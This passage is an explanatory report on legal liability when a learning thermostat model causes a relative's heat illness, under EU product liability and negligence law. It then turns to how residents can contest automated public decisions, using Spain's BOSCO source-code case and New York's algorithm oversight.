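| Software supplier | To let the model learn from overrides | That an empty house produces no overrides | What the model would choose for this house |

Clara knew about Otto but not about the event, and the companies knew about the event but not about Otto.

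### Is anyone to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is morally responsible. He started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both because the machine follows fixed rules. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to data that its maker may never see, so neither the maker nor the owner can predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

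Otto's case fits this argument only in part. Nobody at the software supplier chose a four-degree rise for Clara's house or could have predicted it. But the electricity company had set four degrees as the maximum, even though it knew from complaints that events made some bedrooms very hot. The model's learning explains why Clara's house got the full four degrees, but not why the company allowed that much in a house it knew nothing about.

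Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias's responsibility gap is several problems with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | In Otto's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who can fairly be blamed | No employee meant harm or foresaw this illness |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can understand and explain what happened | The supplier cannot say why the model chose four degrees |
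| Public accountability | An official who can explain the system to citizens | The energy regulator does not know how the model treats homes |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Each company assumes that another one checks for frail residents |

Separating these gaps is useful because a remedy for one can leave the others open. For example, paying Otto would cover his losses but would not reveal why the event happened or reduce the risk of harm next time.

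Blame may also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, discusses accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control, and this protects the system and the companies behind it. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

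Clara is the nearest human in Otto's case. She accepted the terms, chose his room and missed the notice. She deserves some of the blame, since she knew he was frail and the room got hot. But the thermostat maker decided to send a warning about the heat in Otto's room only to a phone in Clara's office.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that people's several ways of holding one another responsible still work when a machine is involved. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks believers in the gap to show exactly when it occurs and why it would matter. A company that uses an unpredictable system knows the system is unpredictable, so the company can be blamed for taking an unreasonable risk. If the risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care, the harm resembles an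 ordinary accident, for which people often accept that nobody is to blame.

This reply is convincing in Otto's case. The electricity company could have set a lower maximum, the maker could have put a warning on the thermostat's own screen, and the supplier could have stopped treating an empty house as if its residents were content. None of these steps required predicting what the model would do on a particular afternoon. However, a duty helps Otto only if he can find out who breached it, and the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

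### What Clara's agreement covers

Suppose the programme's terms state that the electricity company accepts no liability for anything that happens during an event. At most, this limits what Clara can claim. Otto signed nothing, and a contract between two parties cannot normally take away a third person's rights.

The clause may not bind Clara either. EU consumer law lists terms that exclude a business's liability for a customer's death or injury as potentially unfair, and a court can refuse to apply them. The company might also have made Clara promise to reimburse it for claims by visitors. Otto could still sue, but if a court upheld the promise, Clara would bear the cost.

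In some countries, Otto might benefit from Clara's contract. Austrian law recognises contracts with protective effect for third parties, according to *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a survey of central and south-eastern Europe by the law firm Wolf Theiss. Under this doctrine, a company may owe contractual duties of care to people it should expect to be close to its customer, such as members of her household.

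### When software makes a contract

Lawyers use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The word "agent" is misleading, because a human agent owes duties and can be sued, while the law generally treats software as a tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 American model law that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if nobody was aware of what the agents did.

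The United Nations commission on trade law took the same approach in its 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which countries can adopt. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional exception, the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

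Suppose Clara tells her home assistant to "sort out the heat upstairs", and it orders a €900 portable air conditioner. Under the general rule, the order counts as hers. The exception would probably not help her against a shop that received an ordinary order for one air conditioner. If the assistant had ordered 40 for a private house, the shop should have suspected a mistake. A shop that also supplies the assistant might have the recording of what Clara said, which would make it harder for the shop to claim that it did not know about the mistake.

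European consumers have a simpler remedy for most online purchases. Clara can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return. This right would not help her with a non-refundable hotel booking, because it does not cover stays on fixed dates.

Courts have already attributed software's actions to the companies using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at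 the programmer's state of mind to decide what the trader, B2C2, knew, and held that the contracts stood.

Neither case involved an injury, but the principle is also relevant to Otto's claim. An electricity company that uses a model to choose setpoints cannot defend itself by saying that the model chose them.

### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim, Otto would have to show that a company owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused his illness. The duty should not be hard to establish, since a company that turns down cooling in thousands of homes can expect some of them to have older guests.

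Whether the company took reasonable care depends on the risk and on the cost of reducing it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where

- B is the cost of the precaution;
- P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm;
- L is the size of the harm if it happens.

Judges rarely do the calculation, but courts in many countries consider the same factors. Suppose events cause a serious heat illness in one in 50,000 enrolled homes each summer, and the average harm is €200,000. The expected harm is then €4 per home. If asking customers every June whether a frail person lives with them costs 50 cents per home and would prevent half of these illnesses, it would avoid €2 of expected harm per home, so a company that does not ask is negligent by this test. A bedroom sensor that costs €6 a year would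 not be justified in every home, but in a home with a frail resident, where the risk might be one in 2,000, the expected harm is €100 and the sensor would be well worth it.

Otto still has to prove that the missing precaution would have protected him. The June question might not have, because Clara would have answered no, since he didn't arrive until July. A warning on the thermostat's screen with a button to end the event is a better basis for his claim, provided he could have got downstairs to use it.

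He must also show that the event made him ill, since the bedroom would have been hot anyway. Suppose that it would have reached 29 °C without the event, and that 1 in 1,000 people in his condition would fall ill at that temperature, compared with 4 in 1,000 at 33 °C. The probability that the event caused his illness is

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

where R₁ is the risk with the event and R₀ is the risk without it. Here it is (4 − 1) / 4, or 75%. English and American courts generally require a probability above 50%, which means that the event must have more than doubled the risk. Courts elsewhere often require a higher degree of certainty, and 75% may not be enough. Judges are also wary of deciding a case on statistics alone.

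Otto could sue Clara for negligence too. Few people want to sue a niece who has taken them in, though her liability insurance might pay.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, would require Otto to prove that a product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He would not have to prove that anybody was careless. Any injured person can claim, whether or not they bought the product or agreed to its terms, and no contract can exclude the liability.

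The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a company's servers. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer, so Otto can claim against the software supplier if its model was defective. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. The Directive also covers a "related service", a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, but not services in general. Its examples of related services include a voice assistant that controls other products and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge.

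The aggregator's commands are probably a related service, because the thermostat cannot take part in events without them. The thermostat maker is responsible for the commands if it agreed to let the aggregator send them. Merely making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement.

The electricity company is harder to hold liable, even though it made the most important decisions. It supplied no defective product, and calling an event is a business decision. If it had sold the thermostat under its own brand, it would count as a manufacturer. Otherwise, Otto would probably have to sue it for negligence.

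### Was the thermostat defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if the manual warns of the danger. A court has to consider how people can be expected to use the product, what it learns after it is sold and how connected products affect it.

Otto could argue that people expect a thermostat not to let a remote command make an occupied bedroom dangerous. It is no defence in itself that nobody foresaw what the model would learn. According to the Directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Matthias reached nearly the opposite conclusion about moral responsibility, arguing that unpredictability releases the maker from it. Otto can therefore receive compensation under the Directive even if the question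 of moral blame is never settled.

The maker could answer that the thermostat worked properly because it kept the hall at 27 °C, and that most people know upstairs rooms get hotter. A rival product with a bedroom sensor does not by itself prove that this one was defective. A court could reasonably decide either way. Otto would have a much stronger case if the thermostat had lost its internet connection at the end of the event and stayed at 27 °C all evening, because a product that does not remain safe when its connection fails can count as defective.

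### Getting at the evidence

Otto first has to make his claim plausible, perhaps with the hospital's report, the weather records and the temperature history in Clara's app. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the event log, the model's temperature forecasts and earlier complaints, and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must protect the companies' trade secrets.

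The court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The thermostat followed its instructions, so Otto probably could not rely on an obvious malfunction.

Another rule applies when the technology is so complicated that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. Otto then only has to show that a defect, or its link to his illness, is likely. He does not have to explain how the model works. A 75% probability that the event caused his illness might then be enough, even in a country that normally requires more. The company can still try to disprove anything the court presumes.

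Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but they can no longer do so if it came from software, a related service or a missing safety update within their control. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that argument would be weak here because overheated bedrooms are a well-known problem. In Finland they could not use it at all, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by another law firm, Reed Smith.

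If several companies are liable, Otto can claim the full amount from any of them. Clara's mistakes do not reduce what he receives, because she counts as a third party under the Directive. National law might, however, let the company recover part of the money from her. Otto's own carelessness could reduce the amount, for instance if he ignored a warning he had seen. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can sue the importer instead. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In most cases, the right to claim ends ten years after the product went on sale.

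### Old thermostats and late governments

The new rules apply only to products first placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which excluded that day, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". The new rules cover Clara's thermostat if the maker first supplied it in January 2027. If it had been in a shop since November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, even though Otto fell ill in 2028. He would then lack the new rights to evidence, and it would be less clear whether he could claim for a fault in the cloud software.

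A later update might bring an old thermostat under the new rules. The Directive treats a product as newly supplied if an update changes it substantially, for example by adding a function that creates a new danger. An update that let electricity companies change the target temperature could well qualify, but a court would have to decide.

Each EU country also has to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Slovakia and Germany have finished since then. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the German law as the first comprehensive reform of the country's product liability rules since 1989. In late November, Wolf Theiss reported that Austria,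 Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not yet adopted their laws.

A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has put it into national law. If Clara lived in a country that had not yet done so, Otto's claim against the thermostat maker would depend on the older national rules. Judges would have to interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as they could.

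The EU had planned a second law for people who sue over negligence and other faults. The European Commission proposed this law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because governments were unlikely to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the withdrawal became official in October. In December 2025 a committee of the European Parliament voted by a large majority not to challenge the withdrawal in court, which probably ended the proposal for good, according to Bertuzzi's *Withdrawal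 of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (2025).

Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's own law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. This matters most for Otto's claim against the electricity company, since he probably has to prove negligence. He can use the new rights to evidence against the thermostat maker, but may not have them against the company that called the event.

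No court appears to have ruled on an illness caused by a demand response event. No court has ruled under the new Directive either, because it does not yet cover any product. Nicolas expects that German courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation. American courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In an early ruling in 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed.

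### Which losses count

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property.

| Loss | Under the Directive | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Otto's medical costs and lost income | Yes | Negligence |
| His pain and suffering | If national law allows it | Negligence |
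| His ruined insulin | Yes | Negligence |
| Clara's wages while she looks after him | If national law allows claims by indirect victims | Her employer's leave policy |
| The thermostat itself | No | The seller's guarantee |
| A hot, unpleasant afternoon | No | Perhaps a refund under the contract |
| Being unable to change the temperature | No | A complaint, or leaving the programme |
| A higher bill or an unnecessary repair visit | No | The contract |
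| The assistant's €900 purchase | No | Cancellation within 14 days |

The rules also used to exclude property losses below a €500 threshold. Croatia and Hungary have abolished the threshold under the new Directive, so in either country Otto could claim for €150 worth of insulin. Psychological harm also counts if a doctor recognises it as damage to his health, but ordinary annoyance does not.

Most of the losses described in earlier sections are in the lower half of the table. Xcel's customers in Colorado mainly lost comfort and choice, and Lisa Bledsoe's $99 repair visit would be a pure economic loss. Customers in Europe could not recover similar losses under product liability law. This limit is practical, since courts could not hear a case about every overheated home. But it also means that a company can take a great deal of control from many people without paying any of them, as long as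 nobody falls ill.

### If the assistant unlocks the door

Suppose instead that Clara's home assistant misunderstands a remark and unlocks the front door. A thief walks in, breaks a cabinet and takes jewellery worth €5,000.

If the assistant was defective, Clara can claim against its developer. She can also claim against the lock's maker if it presented the assistant as part of its product or agreed to the connection. A maker that only recommended certain brands of assistant is not responsible for the assistant's mistake. The thief's crime does not reduce either company's liability. The same is true if a hacker opens the lock through a security flaw, although Clara could lose some compensation if she neglected to install an update that would have fixed the flaw.

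The cabinet is damaged property, so the Directive covers it. The Directive may not cover the jewellery, because it refers to "damage to, or destruction of" property, and a stolen necklace may be undamaged. Clara's home insurance may be a better source of payment, but some policies exclude theft if there is no sign of forced entry, and there would be no such sign if the assistant unlocked the door.

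## How can residents contest a city's automated decisions?

To contest an automated decision, a resident first has to know that software was involved. She then needs the reasons for the decision, so that she can tell whether the software used the wrong facts or applied the wrong rule. Then she has to reach a person with the power to change the result. If the rule itself is wrong, someone must also change it for everyone else it affects, most of whom will never complain.

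Knowing about an automated decision does not guarantee that a resident can contest it successfully. New York's drivers knew that a bus camera had caught them, but one who fought his mistaken tickets in court had little success. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) describes the traditional idea of accountability as a relationship in which officials must explain and justify their actions to somebody who can question and judge them. By that definition, publishing an explanation is not enough if its readers can't do anything about the decision.

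### Finding out that software was involved

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use, including each tool's purpose, the data it uses and any supplier's involvement, according to the City of New York's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*. This kind of list is often called an algorithm register.

The law covers tools with a material effect on the public. Its definition excludes some AI and includes some tools that are not AI, as a city official explained in testimony that appears in citymeetings.nyc's *local law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The city had worked with 45 agencies on the previous year's list and had just asked 24 more offices, including the City Council, to take part.

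Tom DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller (its chief auditor), has audited the city's oversight of AI twice. His first audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police and the education department. It concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). Agencies had to report certain uses of AI each year, but no rules governed how they used it.

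In August 2026 DiNapoli reported that the city had only partly carried out his three recommendations. According to Smart Cities Dive, it had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for the public to raise concerns about them. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

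The city replied that its March 2026 list documented a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting, wider use of algorithms, or both.

New York State has a similar problem with its own agencies. In the state's first attempt to track its use of AI, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported using it in ways that could directly affect the public (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*). The low number raised concerns that the guidelines were too ambiguous. Residents cannot tell whether an agency that reported nothing uses no such AI or interpreted the guidelines narrowly.

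An incomplete register can still confirm that an agency uses a particular tool, but the agency may also use tools that aren't listed. The register also describes tools only in general terms, so it is more useful to a journalist than to someone who has received a refusal letter. Naming the software in the letter would help that person more.

### How BOSCO refuses an electricity discount

In Spain, a program called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify for a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. It belongs to a national ministry, not a city, but the long dispute over it has produced a detailed record of what happens when outsiders ask a public body how its software makes decisions.

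The household applies to its electricity supplier. Once the application is complete, the supplier has five working days to enter the applicant's details into BOSCO, and those of other household members where necessary. The program has access to government records, including tax and social security data, and returns a result within another five working days. The supplier sees whether the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be checked. The supplier must follow this result, as Spain's Supreme Court explained in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

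BOSCO gives a reason when it cannot complete the check, but not when it finds an applicant ineligible. The court thought it reasonable not to give the supplier more personal information than it needs, such as the fact that an applicant is a victim of gender-based violence. But the ministry had given applicants no other way to learn why BOSCO refused them.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, claimed that BOSCO refused the discount to some widows who were entitled to it and asked large families for consent that the regulations did not require. In September 2018, Civio requested the program's technical specification, test results, source code (the instructions that programmers write) and any other documents that explained how it worked.

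The ministry did not reply in time, which counted as a refusal. In February 2019 the national Transparency Council, which handles complaints about such refusals, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry handed over a description of what the program does and a set of test cases, and Civio went to court for the rest.

### The case for keeping the code secret

Officials argued that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO and that releasing the code would endanger people's data. The head of the technology unit that runs the program warned that an attacker could study the code and find a previously unknown flaw. The ministry's security software might miss the attack, and its suppliers would not yet have a fix. The attacker could then read or alter records of income, disability and gender-based violence. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects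 opening the source code* (2024), the official report also included a warning that attackers might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The government's National Cryptologic Centre advised that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more serious. A court accepted the officials' case in 2021, and a higher court agreed in 2024. The first judge also considered the allegations of errors unfounded, because the documents already released showed how BOSCO worked.

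Disclosure can also help people cheat. Goldsmith and Yang describe SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that looks for financial irregularities in public purchasing. If SALER flagged contracts above a certain threshold, a dishonest official who knew the threshold could split a large contract into smaller ones. Keeping the threshold secret would be sensible, though an auditor should still be able to see it.

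BOSCO would be much harder to cheat in this way. The conditions for the discount are already in published regulations, and the program can check an applicant's claims against government records. Somebody who read the code would mainly learn whether it followed the regulations.

### Why the court ordered its release

In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned the earlier decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The court agreed that copyright protected the program, and rejected Civio's argument that the code was in effect a regulation and therefore exempt from copyright. But Spanish law allows officials to withhold information on grounds such as copyright only if doing so is justified and proportionate, so the court weighed the harm from disclosure against the public interest.

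The judges reasoned that copyright's main purpose is to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose matters less when a public body has written a program to perform a public duty. Officials could reduce any remaining risk by making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement or forbidding it to publish the code.

The judges accepted that disclosing the code carried some security risk. However, the National Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program, so if it were decisive, nobody could ever obtain public source code. The code also contained no applicants' data. The court pointed out that outside experts might find flaws early enough for the ministry to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, Radar COVID.

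The court held that Civio needed the code even though it already had the description and the test cases, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the law.

If eligibility depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the applicant has a disability, those facts can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A document with 50 test cases leaves 974 combinations unchecked, and an error affecting widows could be among them. The written description can't rule out such errors either, because it records what the programmers meant to build. It could be correct even if they wrote "and" in the program where the regulation has "or".

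The ministry could also let outsiders submit thousands of invented applications and see the results. This would reveal much less to an attacker than publishing the code. A simple script could try all 1,024 combinations in the example and would probably find most errors of the kind Civio alleged. But income is a number, not a yes-or-no fact, so testers could miss an error at an income they had not tried. They would also have to trust that the test version matched the one suppliers use. Test access would be a good minimum for every program that decides who gets a public benefit, and the code should be available when the results look wrong.

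The court decided that transparency may sometimes require access to a public program's code, particularly when the software decides on social rights, but the ruling does not give everyone a right to every program's code. The court gave weight to the fact that BOSCO refused people without giving reasons and that no independent authority checked such programs. These arguments would also apply to a city program that refused housing benefit without an explanation. They are weaker for traffic signals, where residents mainly need to know what goals the engineers set for the software.

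In a discussion of requests for source code, Madrid's city government described the judgment as especially relevant (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025).

Anyone in Spain can make such a request without giving a reason. But the judges also considered Civio's reasons for wanting the code and its role as a public watchdog. Few residents could have spent seven years on the case, as Civio did.

Even after winning in court, residents could not have counted on getting the code. Civio's *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones* reports that the foundation still did not have it in early December 2026, more than a year after the judgment, and complains that nobody in government had faced any consequences for the delay.

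Other public bodies have also ignored orders to release information. In its report on its work in 2025, Civio counted 942 transparency rulings that regional and local authorities had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and another 324 at central government level. It did not count the obeyed rulings, so these figures don't show how often authorities fail to comply. But they suggest that a right to information needs a deadline and a penalty to be of much use.

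### Who can change a refusal?

A refused applicant does not need the source code if somebody will review her case and correct any mistake. With BOSCO, that person is hard to find, because the ministry's program makes the decision and the private supplier that tells her about it cannot change it.

The regulations send a rejected applicant to the consumer complaints service. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that BOSCO's result is treated as a preliminary step, while the final act is the company's decision whether to include the discount in the bill. Since that act is private, the applicant has to use consumer law instead of challenging it in the administrative courts. She has to complain about a company that only passed on the ministry's answer, without knowing why she failed.

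Officials argued that BOSCO was just a tool within an ordinary procedure and that applicants could still challenge the outcome. That argument is reasonable if an official re-examines the facts, but weak if the official only runs the same program again and gets the same result.

Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI moves officials' discretion, their freedom to choose between possible actions, to different levels of government rather than simply removing it. Civil servants who use SALER treat its alerts as starting points and can disregard them, so a company under suspicion can still argue its case to a person. With BOSCO, the supplier's staff have no such freedom. The people who write and approve the program make the important choices, and an applicant is unlikely ever to meet them.

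Even a good appeals service helps only those who use it. Suppose a program wrongly denies a discount to 1,000 widows, 50 of them appeal and 40 win. The other 960 still pay full price. If officials instead correct the rule and rerun the old applications, all 1,000 can get the discount. The service should therefore look for several successful appeals with the same cause and report them to someone who can change the program.

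### What data protection law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights when software alone makes a decision that has legal consequences for them or affects them to a similar degree. The organisation must give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences when it collects their data, and again if they ask for access to it.

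Spain's data protection agency decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions and doesn't merely look up information. An applicant can therefore seek an explanation without first winning a case about source code. But the Tribunal Supremo pointed out that the GDPR's duty to explain is different from a duty to release the code, though the GDPR does not rule out releasing it.

These rights are of little help against many city systems. When a traffic signal makes a pedestrian wait two minutes, that is not a decision about her as an individual, and the system may have no data about her. A parking fine concerns one person, but if an employee checks the photograph before the fine goes out, the city can argue that software did not decide alone.

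Whether that argument is fair depends on what the employee does. Someone who can check the parking rules and cancel the fine is making a decision, but a hurried glance at the photograph would also be recorded as human review. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidies that found a similar gap in a computer system, which recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. A city that relies on human review should at least publish how many cases each reviewer handles and how often reviewers overrule the software.

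The right to an explanation also covers only a person's own case. A widow might learn that BOSCO took her pension into account, but not that it had refused hundreds of other widows. Someone has to compare the cases to find that pattern, which is why groups like Civio want access to the rules.

### When a supplier owns the software

Spain's ministry could have released BOSCO's code because it owned the program, but a city that rents its software may be unable to do the same. The supplier may have written the program for many customers, and its competitors would want to see how it works. The Tribunal Supremo gave copyright less weight because BOSCO was a public program outside the commercial market, so a private supplier would probably have a stronger case for secrecy.

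Goldsmith and Yang list fragmented responsibility as a risk of AI in city government. In a camera system, for example, the supplier may maintain the software, one public agency may provide the parking rules and another may review the fines. A driver should not have to work out which of them made a mistake before getting her money back. The public body that issues the fine should refund her and then settle with its supplier.

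To do that, the city needs the right terms in its contract with the supplier. It should ask for them before signing, while the supplier still wants the business.

| Contract term | What it lets the city do |
|---|---|
| A record of the data, settings and software version behind each decision | Give a resident the reasons in her case |
| Access to the maps, rules and code | Find an error that affects many people |
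| Power to suspend a rule and reverse its results | Correct mistakes without waiting for the supplier |
| Notice before an update changes how the system decides | Test the new version first |
| Permission to show the code to courts and independent experts | Allow outside checks while protecting trade secrets |

A city can go further by commissioning its own software. Spanish law recognises that public bodies can own the rights to programs that contractors develop for them. Ownership makes disclosure easier, but the city then has to pay maintenance costs that a supplier would otherwise spread across many customers. A small town may be better off buying a standard product with a strong right to inspect it.

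The suggested terms would probably raise the price, and they would do little unless someone enforced them. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* examined MyCity, an online portal for the city's services and benefits. It found that the city, which had spent $100 million on the portal by then, had managed the project poorly and failed to oversee the contracts properly. The audit did not concern automated decisions, but a city that struggles to confirm that a supplier has delivered a website will have more difficulty checking how an algorithm treats people.

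### Changing the rule for everyone

Residents can have the most influence on a rule before the city starts using it. San Diego, for example, requires its council to approve surveillance technology, so residents can object in public before the city installs cameras. The council can then refuse the purchase or attach conditions, which no individual appeal could achieve.

San Diego's streetlight cameras gained a new use after the council had approved them, so an approval should also state what the system may do, who may use the data and which later changes need another vote. Another vote makes sense when a change gives the system a new purpose or applies it to a new group of people, but not for every two-second change to a green light.

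The available tools help at different steps.

| Tool | Knowing | Reasons | Changing one result | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | Yes, if complete | General purpose only | No | Only through public pressure |
| Request for documents or code | Yes, if somebody asks | The rule, not the individual case | No | Can reveal an error |
| GDPR explanation | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes, in general terms | Can support an appeal | Rarely |
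| Individual appeal | No | Only if officials give them | Yes, if the reviewer has the power | Only if officials look for patterns |
| Council approval | Before the system arrives | The system's purpose | No | Yes |

New York's City Council passed laws in 2025 that require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' automated tools, assess their risks and set up a process for public complaints. If the same staff handle complaints and examine the tools, they could notice when many people report the same fault and find its cause. The office would also need the power to make an agency stop using a faulty tool, or at least respond publicly.

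The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions. By late August, it had announced nothing more about the office's plans. The 2023 reporting cycle alone included 45 agencies, so each of the six employees would have seven or eight to watch.
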